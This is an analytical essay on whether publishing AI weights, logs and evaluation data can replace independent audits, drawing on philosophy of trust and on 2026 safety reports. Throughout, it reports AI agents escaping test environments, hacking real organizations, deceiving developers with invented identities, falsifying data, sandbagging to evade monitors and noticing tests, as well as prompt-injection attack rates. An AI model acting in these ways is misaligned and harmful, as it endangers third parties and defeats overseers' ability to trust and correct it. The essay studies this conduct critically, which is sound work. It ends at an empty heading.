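# Can releasing AI weights, logs and evaluation data replace an independent audit of safety claims?

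## Safety claims, the evidence behind them and the people who check them

Companies that develop large AI models make claims about their safety, such as that a model lacks the skill to help with a dangerous task, that it seldom oversteps its instructions, or that filters stop harmful requests. Many of these safety claims appear in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. To decide whether to believe a claim, people outside the company can examine the evidence it has released publicly, or they can rely on an independent audit, in which qualified people whom the company does not control examine the evidence, including the part that stays confidential.

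OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether the model would attack systems outside its assigned task. OpenAI built the test after an incident in July 2026, when agents running on its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". For the new test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no authority to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the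 time. OpenAI's launch post gives what seems to be the same comparison as 48% against 0%, perhaps at other settings.

To know that the zero is true, an outsider would need the problems, the exact version of the model, the number of runs, the record of each run and the rule for what counts as a substantial attack. She would also need to know that nobody had trained Astra specifically to pass this test. OpenAI writes that it built no training environments for that purpose, but she has only the company's word for this.

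Even if OpenAI's result of zero is correct, it does not settle how Astra behaves in other tests. For the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, and Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its reasoning, so UK AISI does not yet know how far the finding applies to real systems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's test covers two planted services in unusually hard exercises. Six days after publication, OpenAI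 added a warning that the zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Safety claims differ in what they are about, and therefore in what would refute them.

| Kind | Form of the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model cannot do X | One run in which the model does X |
| Propensity | The model does not tend to do X | A clearly higher rate of X in the settings that matter |
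| Safeguard | Something blocks X | An attack that gets past the block |
| Process | We tested and decided in this way | A record or a witness to the contrary |
| Absence | No other incidents occurred | One further incident |

Capability claims are often comparative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. OpenAI makes a bolder claim about Astra, saying its evaluations indicate that the model is "not able" to hide working reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) reports only that the company has seen no evidence of such hiding. Tests can support only the weaker claim, since a model may fail because the tester prompted it badly or because it held back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to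 sandbag, can evade the monitors meant to catch it.

Propensity claims are about how often a model behaves a certain way in a particular setting. The planted-flag result is one example. Another comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior, found in so short a time, were not substantial evidence that the model behaves well or badly.

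A safeguard claim concerns the barriers around or inside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its claim that added safeguards prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity applies only to Fable. How strong a barrier appears depends on who attacks it and how often. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and reported that the defense had a success rate of 99.79% per query. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that it selected itself, and estimated an 8.5% chance that an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed at least once.

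Process claims describe what the company did. OpenAI states that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls, and that it built one of its tests only after Astra's training had ended. No experiment on the model could confirm either statement, because the evidence is in internal records and employees' memories.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how fragile an absence claim can be. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April. In August, while assembling records for METR, a non-profit evaluator, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to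 about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company reported no other case of similar or worse severity. The wider search found the four known incidents again, which counts in its favor. Its conclusion still depends on which records the first scan picked out and on the judgment of a reviewer from the same model family as the models under review.

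### Weights, transcripts, chains of thought and evaluation data

Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Anyone who holds them can run the model on a computer without the developer's help, examine the computation inside it and retrain it. Some companies publish their models' weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba among the developers of open flagship models. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, but it encrypts its stored copies of Astra.

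A transcript records the inputs, the outputs and every use of a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, in one run. A log is a collection of transcripts. Transcripts can be very long. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Developers publish few transcripts. Anthropic released the one from the incident that worried it most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. In July, it had said that it could not yet release others without exposing the affected organizations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious misbehavior. The system card briefly describes four of them.

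Many transcripts include a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can reveal why a model did something, but its reliability is doubtful. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. By September, the company thought that the model's own statements did not justify so strong a claim. OpenAI grants outside testers access to chains of thought case by case. Apollo could read Astra's on two of its three days of testing, but it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

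Evaluation data are the test questions, the scoring rules, the model's answers and the scores. Developers commonly publish the scores, and sometimes enough of the rest for a reader to redo part of the work. For HealthBench Professional, a test of how well a model serves clinicians, OpenAI reports Astra's raw score (68.2), the average length of its answers (3,185 characters) and a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Anyone can do the sum:

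68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

This is the adjusted score that OpenAI reports. But the sum would also come out right if the test had been badly run. On September 22, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench figures because the original runs were misconfigured. A reader needs the answers and the settings to find an error like that.

### How much developers disclose

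The Transparency Index gives the best overall measure of disclosure, though it dates from December 2025, before the 2026 models. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether a developer discloses the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk evaluations. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

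Some of the fall may come from changes in measurement, since the researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and had to gather the information themselves for six companies that submitted no report. But some of it is clearly real, as AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 and no longer does.

Companies do disclose evaluations, but often without the detail an outsider would need to reproduce them. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters because a model that has already seen the questions will score higher than its abilities warrant, a problem known as contamination. Training data are among the things companies disclose least. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the Index's score sheet for OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini, gives the company one point in total across the first 29 indicators,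 which concern data and computing power. OpenAI earned it by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

Publishing weights is a poor sign of openness about everything else. Among companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 on the Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30. A point on the Index also means only that a company disclosed something, and what it disclosed may be wrong. None of the hundred indicators covers the transcripts of a developer's own safety tests.

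### Three depths of access

The shallowest way to examine a model is to send it inputs and study its outputs. Any customer can do this with the finished product, including its filters. Outside testers can get more access. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5, and that those working on biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safety measures. Comparing these versions helps to distinguish what a model can do from what it will do for the public. OpenAI also uses "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones.

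Inspecting and retraining a model are deeper checks that require its weights, or a developer willing to do the work for an outsider. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside experts to review the method and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organizations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. Inspection can reveal things that questioning would miss. When Anthropic studied the internal activity of Mythos 5, it found weak signs that the model's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state indicated.

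The remaining level of access is to documents and staff, which auditors especially need to check claims about a developer's processes. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

The three depths of access are not cumulative. The review that Anthropic was discussing with METR in July included all the transcripts and the ability to query the models, with no mention of weights. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it as she likes but has no right to see any memo about how the company tested it.

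### Who checks the claims

Companies do most of the checking themselves, and their own teams ran the planted-flag test and the replay of coding tasks. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, and firms such as Gray Swan, test some models before release, usually in a hurry and under contracts that can give the developer a say over publication. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days with Astra. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. NPR also describes a newer arrangement at Anthropic that will give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access like that of employees, although Accenture already has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. Governments also have their own testers, including UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and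 Innovation. Researchers with no tie to a developer rely on public information, as academics largely did for the Transparency Index. Journalists occasionally uncover information that developers have not disclosed. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters made it public.

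Only a few of these people ever see confidential evidence, and everyone else has to trust them. Wider release might avoid this through transparency, by letting readers judge the sources for themselves. An audit relies instead on objectivity, meaning that a trained investigator works in a disciplined way that leaves little room for their own wishes to affect the result. If OpenAI published the planted-flag problems, the transcript of every run and the weights of Astra, would anyone still need to send an auditor into the company?

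## Transparency and objectivity as two grounds for belief

Suppose OpenAI published the planted-flag problems, every transcript and the weights. A reader might then believe the reported zero because she had gone through the runs herself, or because somebody she trusts had. These are different grounds for belief, and people often appeal to one while relying on the other.

A reader believes a claim on grounds of transparency when she has the evidence and reasoning behind it and is convinced by her own assessment of them. She believes it on grounds of objectivity when she accepts it because trained people reached it by a disciplined method, whether or not she has seen the evidence. A belief based on transparency should survive the removal of the author's name and credentials, while one based on objectivity should survive the loss of access to the evidence, provided the reader still knows who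 examined it and how.

By this test, much of what passes for transparency is trust in other people. Someone who trusts a published result "because the data are public" has seldom looked at the data. She assumes that competent people have looked and would have complained if they had found a problem. That may well be sensible, and most readers of any released safety evidence would be making the same assumption.

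Reproducibility, accountability and neutrality are easy to confuse with transparency and objectivity. A result is reproducible if somebody else can follow the same procedure and get the same answer, even if the procedure is bad. In early September, anyone could have repeated OpenAI's HealthBench calculation for Astra and got the company's figure, which came from misconfigured runs. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a claim and faces consequences if it is false. An anonymous leak can be fully transparent even though nobody is accountable for it. A sworn statement makes the signer accountable without showing the reader any evidence. Neutrality means having no stake in the outcome. A neutral person may have no method at all, and a partisan may follow a method strict enough to make him accept a result he dislikes. An auditor ought to have both neutrality and a strict method,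 since neutrality reduces the wish for a particular answer and the method limits the effect of any wish that remains.

### Weinberger's argument and the older idea of method

In 2009 David Weinberger, of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, argued that transparency had taken over some of objectivity's role. His essay *Transparency is the new objectivity*, published on Joho the Blog, is mainly about journalism. He argues that everyone describes the world from some point of view, so a reporter who claims objectivity is hiding his biases. At the 2004 Democratic convention, Weinberger asked Walter Mears, a Pulitzer-winning journalist who was blogging there, whom he supported for president. Mears replied, in Weinberger's paraphrase, that nobody could trust his writing if he told, and Weinberger answered that readers had to know before they could trust it.

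Weinberger argues that readers valued objectivity because it gave them "a stopping point for belief". Once a source was objective and well informed, they could stop inquiring. He attributes this to the limits of paper, on which following up a footnote took time and usually failed. On the web, an author can link to her sources, and a reader who follows the links can see what the author assumed and correct for it. Weinberger concludes that transparency "subsumes" objectivity, because anyone who claims to be objective should be willing to show the sources, disagreements and personal assumptions behind the report.

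Weinberger's thesis is narrower than the slogan. He excludes science, and he keeps a role for credentials in settled matters because nobody could verify everything they know. He wants transparency on questions that people still dispute. AI safety testing is hard to place in this scheme because it is experimental science but also highly unsettled.

The argument about links also has a gap, because a link makes a source easier to reach but not easier to judge. When a reader checked a newspaper report of a politician's speech, most of the effort went into getting the text. A transcript of a model's ten-hour hacking run is harder to judge than to get.

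Defenders of objectivity have a different complaint, that Weinberger attacks something they never claimed. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Liberty and the News* (1920) that reporters should adopt the discipline of science because they could not free themselves of bias. That same year, he and Charles Merz checked three years of the *New York Times*'s coverage of the Russian Revolution against a few events that nobody still disputed. The paper had reported about ninety times that the Bolshevik government had fallen or was about to fall. Lippmann and Merz blamed the hopes and fears of reporters and editors, and the remedy for these was a better method. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel took up the idea in *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), arguing that journalists can never be objective but their method should be.

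Weinberger has a good answer to this, which is that readers can't see whether a newsroom follows its method any more than they can see what a reporter is thinking, so they have only the newsroom's word for it. Kovach and Rosenstiel largely concede the point, since openness about sources and methods is one of their own rules of verification. Nieman Lab's *On transparency, objectivity, and the near occasion of subjectivity* (2009) asked why journalism could not aim for both transparency and objectivity.

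People who base belief on transparency and people who base it on objectivity both want the method to be public. They can still disagree about whether readers must also see the evidence, or whether it is enough that someone independent has seen it. Newspapers have long faced this question with confidential sources.

### Rules and trained judgment

Method can itself mean two different things. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced the idea of objectivity through scientific atlases, the books of reference images from which researchers learn what a crystal, a skull or a snowflake looks like. In the nineteenth century, many atlas makers adopted what Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity. They tried to keep their own will from shaping the images by leaving the work to an instrument or a fixed procedure. The British physicist Arthur Worthington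 had for years drawn the splash of a falling drop as a symmetrical crown and treated lopsided splashes as accidents. When he managed to photograph the splashes in 1894, he found that lopsided splashes were normal.

In the twentieth century, scientists in several fields found that a faithful image was often of little use until someone interpreted it. Daston and Galison call the ideal that emerged "trained judgment." Their examples include the 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings by Frederic and Erna Gibbs, who hoped to train readers to diagnose from patterns that no explicit measurement captured.

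AI evaluations need both transparency and objectivity. A mechanical rule can determine whether a model retrieved a secret string, and anyone who applies the rule to the same transcript will get the same answer. Determining whether a model mounted a "substantial" attack requires judgment. A grading program can apply a definition of "substantial" consistently, but a person has to decide where to draw the line and review the cases near it.

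Mechanical objectivity goes well with release, because a developer can publish a procedure and let others run it. Trained judgment is harder to share, because publishing the material does not give readers the skill to interpret it. This gives outsiders some reason to distrust it, since they cannot tell an expert who sees a pattern that no rule captures from one who sees what he wants to see. The best defense is to test the judgment by having several experts read the same material independently, then comparing their answers with each other and, where possible, with what later proved to be true. Evaluators could do this with transcripts, and outsiders would learn more from the results than from any assurance of expertise.

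### Why access is not understanding

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, warned against equating openness with trust in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002). She observed that public bodies were disclosing more than ever, but the public did not seem to trust them more. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and large amounts of unsorted information can make deception easier. She argued that people need information whose reliability they can assess.

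O'Neill later sat on the working group behind *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report recommends "intelligent openness", which has four requirements. Data must be accessible, so that people can find and obtain them, and intelligible to those who want to scrutinize them. They must be assessable, so that a reader can judge how reliable the data are and whether the people who made them were competent or had something to gain. They must also be usable by others. If Anthropic posted the 481 million records from its incident search as bare files, it would meet the first requirement and perhaps none of the others.

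A defender of plain release can reply that most of the public doesn't need to understand the data, as long as one competent reader finds the fault and announces it. The defender might add that making data intelligible involves selecting and arranging them, and that the company would do the selecting. That seems right, and it is a reason to publish the raw record along with any guide to it. But the argument for plain release assumes that a competent reader will examine the data, and that everyone else can recognize that reader as competent.

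The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig worried that understanding a disclosure often takes more attention than a reasonable person will give it, and that people then fall back on suspicion. According to Harvard Law School's *In The New Republic, Lessig warns against too much transparency*, his essay "Against Transparency" (2009) discusses a campaign for members of Congress to post their daily calendars online, which had won pledges from 92 candidates. A stranger who finds a donor's name in a senator's calendar will draw a conclusion that may be wrong. People who read a transcript in which a model writes about deceiving its testers may do the same.

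John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) extended the point to science. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone or was competent to vouch for every part of it. If anybody knew the result, each of them knew it partly on trust. Hardwig concluded that a layperson is often more rational when she defers to experts than when she thinks a question through for herself, because her own judgment on such a matter is worse.

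She still has to decide whom to defer to. If she cannot assess the experts' reasons, her trust looks blind, and someone who sounds confident can exploit it. Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: how each argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties such as credentialing bodies rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often each has been right before.

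Counting heads is less useful than it looks. Suppose that expert X asserts a claim C and that Y then agrees. How much Y's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees | X asserts C, and C is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts C, and C is false)

Y's agreement with X is evidence for a claim only to the extent that Y would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities equal 1, their ratio is 1, and the novice learns nothing from Y's agreement. Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's own test runs raises the same doubt about whether the reviewer's agreement is evidence.

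Goldman puts most weight on track records, and he argues that novices can use them. A layperson cannot check an astronomer's calculations, but she can go outside on the predicted day and see whether there is an eclipse. This method is harder to apply to AI safety, because few predictions about a model's behavior come with a date, and the field is so young that hardly any evaluator has a long record. Laypeople can still judge some outcomes. When a fourth incident surfaced in August, anyone could count it against the review that had found three.

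C. Thi Nguyen's "Transparency Is Surveillance" (2022) argues that demanding more openness from experts can damage their work. An expert who must justify every decision to the public will be tempted to invent reasons the public can follow, or to make only decisions that have such reasons. One of his examples is the rating of charities by how little they spend on overheads. Donors can understand that number, so charities have a motive to keep it low, even where spending more on staff would do more good. A safety evaluator who has to defend each finding to a hostile public might likewise drop findings that rest on a feel for how models behave and keep those that come with a score.

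Nguyen accepts the objection that lazy and corrupt experts would also like to be excused from giving reasons. He thinks that transparency exposes bias and corruption but also undermines expertise, so one must weigh the two effects. His argument is weaker against requiring experts to justify themselves to other experts. A second evaluator who has read thousands of transcripts can follow reasons that a newspaper reader could not, and can tell when those reasons are bad.

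### A proof that a machine can check

Mathematics seems to avoid these problems. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The checking depends on a small core program. A reader who trusts that program can believe a theorem whose proof has passed the check, without trusting the author or understanding the argument.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions, which software can check, of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. The other results have only a written text, so the reader must find someone who can follow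 it.

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, within a day of their release, because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If outsiders found the sign error, releasing the papers led to its discovery within hours, as defenders of release hope. If OpenAI found it, the episode is evidence for checking before publication.

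Either way, most of the reading remains to be done, even for experts with full access to work in their own subject. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, went through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another number theorist found even the list of abstracts, about forty pages long, overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried reading the paper on one of his favorite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

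Expert reading works when experts have time for it. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such cases "is hard to establish without expert review". After specialists responded, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct and gave up one it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. This example covers only ten proofs, and experts may not have time to review many more.

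Even where a Lean proof exists, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If a theorem accidentally begins with a condition that no number can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of it at once, even though the theorem applies to no numbers. Lean's website runs a leaderboard on which a computer verifies the solutions automatically, but new problem statements have to go through careful review. GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, similarly advises newcomers who let AI write their Lean code to keep the bare theorem statements in a separate folder and check the finished proofs against them.

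A Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof of a true theorem, but the written argument was still wrong.

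They then turned to OpenAI's most famous result, the September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is right, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still expects the Lean code to contain a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *Slopocalypse* (2026), asks whether anyone can then rely on the Lean checks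 for the hundreds of other results.

Formal proof still greatly reduces how much has to be taken on trust. A claim that once required trust in an author, a referee and a journal now requires someone to read a few lines of definitions carefully. OpenAI's handling of another result shows how much worse off readers are without a formal proof. In late October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times, it is withholding the 1,147 pages while five physicists decide what to do with them, and the five want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. Outsiders can't see the evidence and don't yet have an expert verdict.

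### A scan that anyone can hold

A patient who asks for her CT scan will usually get it. Even if the file is complete, authentic and hers to share, she still won't know whether the gray smudge in her left lung matters.

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe measured this gap in "The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again" (2013). They asked 24 radiologists and a group of untrained people to look for nodules, small and possibly cancerous growths, in lung scans. The radiologists found 55% of the nodules and the untrained people found 12%. Both groups had the same images and instructions, so the difference came from training. But trained people can still miss what they aren't looking for. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla many times the size of a nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't notice it.

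Having the file mainly lets the patient take it to another radiologist. She still depends on experts, but she can choose among them and have the second check the first. A biopsy or the passage of time will often reveal what the smudge was, so radiologists' readings can also be checked against the outcome, much as a layperson in Goldman's example can check a predicted eclipse by watching for it.

### Which of the two a safety claim resembles

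Parts of a safety claim resemble the machine-checked proof. Anyone with the model's answers and the scoring rule can recompute a score without trusting the developer's arithmetic. The difficulty with the formal statement also applies here. Recomputing the planted-flag result could confirm that it was zero, but no computation can confirm that attacks on two planted services are a good measure of whether the model respects the limits of its authority.

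Most of the evidence is more like a medical scan, which takes expertise to interpret. Anthropic's own experts had the full transcripts, yet they changed their minds between July and September about whether Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation. An outsider with the same files should not expect to settle the question quickly, and there is no definitive test, comparable to a biopsy, that would confirm the answer.

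A safety claim is in some ways harder to check than the scan or the proof. The model may notice that it is being tested, as Astra often did with Apollo, and the developer chooses which runs to publish. That choice matters a great deal for claims about a model in general. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the failures as well. The failures don't affect whether a published proof is correct, but they are essential for anyone who wants to know how capable the model is.

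Nearly all safety claims are about a model's overall behavior. For example, no number of harmless transcripts can show that a model never attacks a hospital's network unless the reader also knows what the developer left out. Any argument that release can replace an audit therefore depends first on the record being complete.

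## The argument that release is enough, premise by premise

The case for release is older than large AI models, and its most persuasive form comes from cryptography. An insecure cipher scrambles and unscrambles messages just as well as a secure one, so nobody can tell them apart by using them. In *Open Source and Security*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that only years of examination by many experts can show which is secure. Experts will put in that time only if they can publish what they find, so the cipher has to be public. He thought a secret cipher was much riskier than a public one, whoever the company had paid to evaluate it in confidence. The US government was then choosing a new encryption standard from five public candidates, and Schneier expected the world's best cryptographers to spend thousands of hours on them, more time than any company could pay for.

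Eric Raymond, an American programmer, explained the success of the Linux operating system in a similar way. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he describes how Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released more than one new version a day and treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond summarized the lesson as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's Law. Having many users helps because they bring different tools and ways of thinking, so a fault that baffles the author may be obvious to one of them. These people select themselves by being interested enough to use the program, learn how it works and try to fix it.

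Advocates of open AI models have adopted both arguments. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) holds that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its 1,821 signatories include Schneier and Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that open weights let outsiders look for discrepancies between a developer's claims and its model's behavior. These outsiders can include regulators, civil society groups and companies that build on the model. In August, Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that usually opposes Meta, agreed with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on open models, saying that people need to be able to examine the AI systems they use.

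The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that broad access to powerful systems can help with risks such as cyberattacks, as the history of open-source software suggests. The writer Josh Bernoff objects in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"* that companies that are behind always argue for openness because it erodes the leaders' advantage. Zuckerberg's commercial interest is a good reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it.

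A developer might win over one auditor, however skilled, but it cannot win over everyone who reads a public release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favor of audits, acknowledges that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Suppose this pressure gives any expert who finds a serious flaw a 30% chance of keeping quiet about it. If five experts found the flaw separately, the chance that all of them would keep quiet is only about 0.2% (0.3⁵). This calculation assumes that the experts decide independently, which they do not if they all hope for grants or jobs from the same few companies.

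Release also lets people recheck a claim whenever they like. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by governments, says that open weights make it easier for researchers to detect flaws and that nobody can recall downloaded copies. The report treats the second fact as a danger, since a harmful model stays in circulation, but the copies' permanence also means that the company cannot withdraw the evidence, and a researcher with a better method can test the same file five years later.

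Schneier and Raymond disagree about how much testing by users can uncover, which matters for AI. Raymond's law is about people who run a program and report or fix what breaks. Microsoft's *linuss law aka many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2006) pointed out that the law isn't limited to open source. A closed AI product with millions of customers has plenty of testers too. Schneier thought that no amount of this kind of testing could uncover a security flaw. Release adds less than its advocates suppose if safety faults in AI models resemble ordinary bugs, because customers will run into many of them anyway. If the faults resemble security flaws, release is valuable, but mainly to experts.

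### The five premises

None of these advocates says outright that release makes audits unnecessary, although Schneier comes close. To reach that conclusion, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. The release contains the evidence that bears on the claim (completeness).
2. The evidence is genuine and concerns the system that people use (authenticity).
3. Some readers can interpret it (competence).
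4. Some of those readers will do the work in time (effort).
5. Other people can recognize what those readers find and act on it (uptake).
6. Therefore, outsiders will learn whether the claim is true without an independent audit.

All five premises must hold for the same claim at the same time. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only about 33%. But an auditor also needs complete and genuine evidence, skill, time and an audience, so a weak premise favors an audit only where an auditor would do better on that premise.

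### Completeness and authenticity

Outsiders can't confirm that a release is complete, because they can't see what is missing. Even a full set of weights leaves out the training data, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) names as perhaps the most important thing researchers may still need. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that meaningful assurance requires access to non-public information about the organization as well as the technology.

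An advocate can answer that companies should release more. Some research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, already come with their training data, training code and intermediate versions. She can add that even an incomplete release may contain a run that refutes a capability claim. Both replies are sound, but some evidence can never be public. Test questions about biological weapons would help people who want to build them, and transcripts of a real break-in expose the victim. An auditor can read such material in confidence, which gives her an advantage over the public as long as the company doesn't choose which files she sees.

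Authenticity is partly a technical problem, because a transcript is a text file that anyone can edit. When a file is made, the developer can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Outsiders can later recompute the hash, and if it doesn't match the published one, the file has been altered. But the hashes would also match if the file had been false from the start.

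Released weights may also be genuine but belong to a different model from the one the safety claim covers. Testing the weights of gpt-oss reveals little about Astra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag at several months. People who test open weights are therefore usually studying weaker models than the ones that worry people most. Even Meta plans to open only some of its models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

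Someone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged hardly needs to worry about authenticity, because the file she tests is the system she uses. An audit of a closed service can't easily match that, since the company may update the service the next day. But many people use open models that someone else has retrained for a particular purpose. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Tests of the original file may then be poor evidence about the retrained version.

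### Competence and effort

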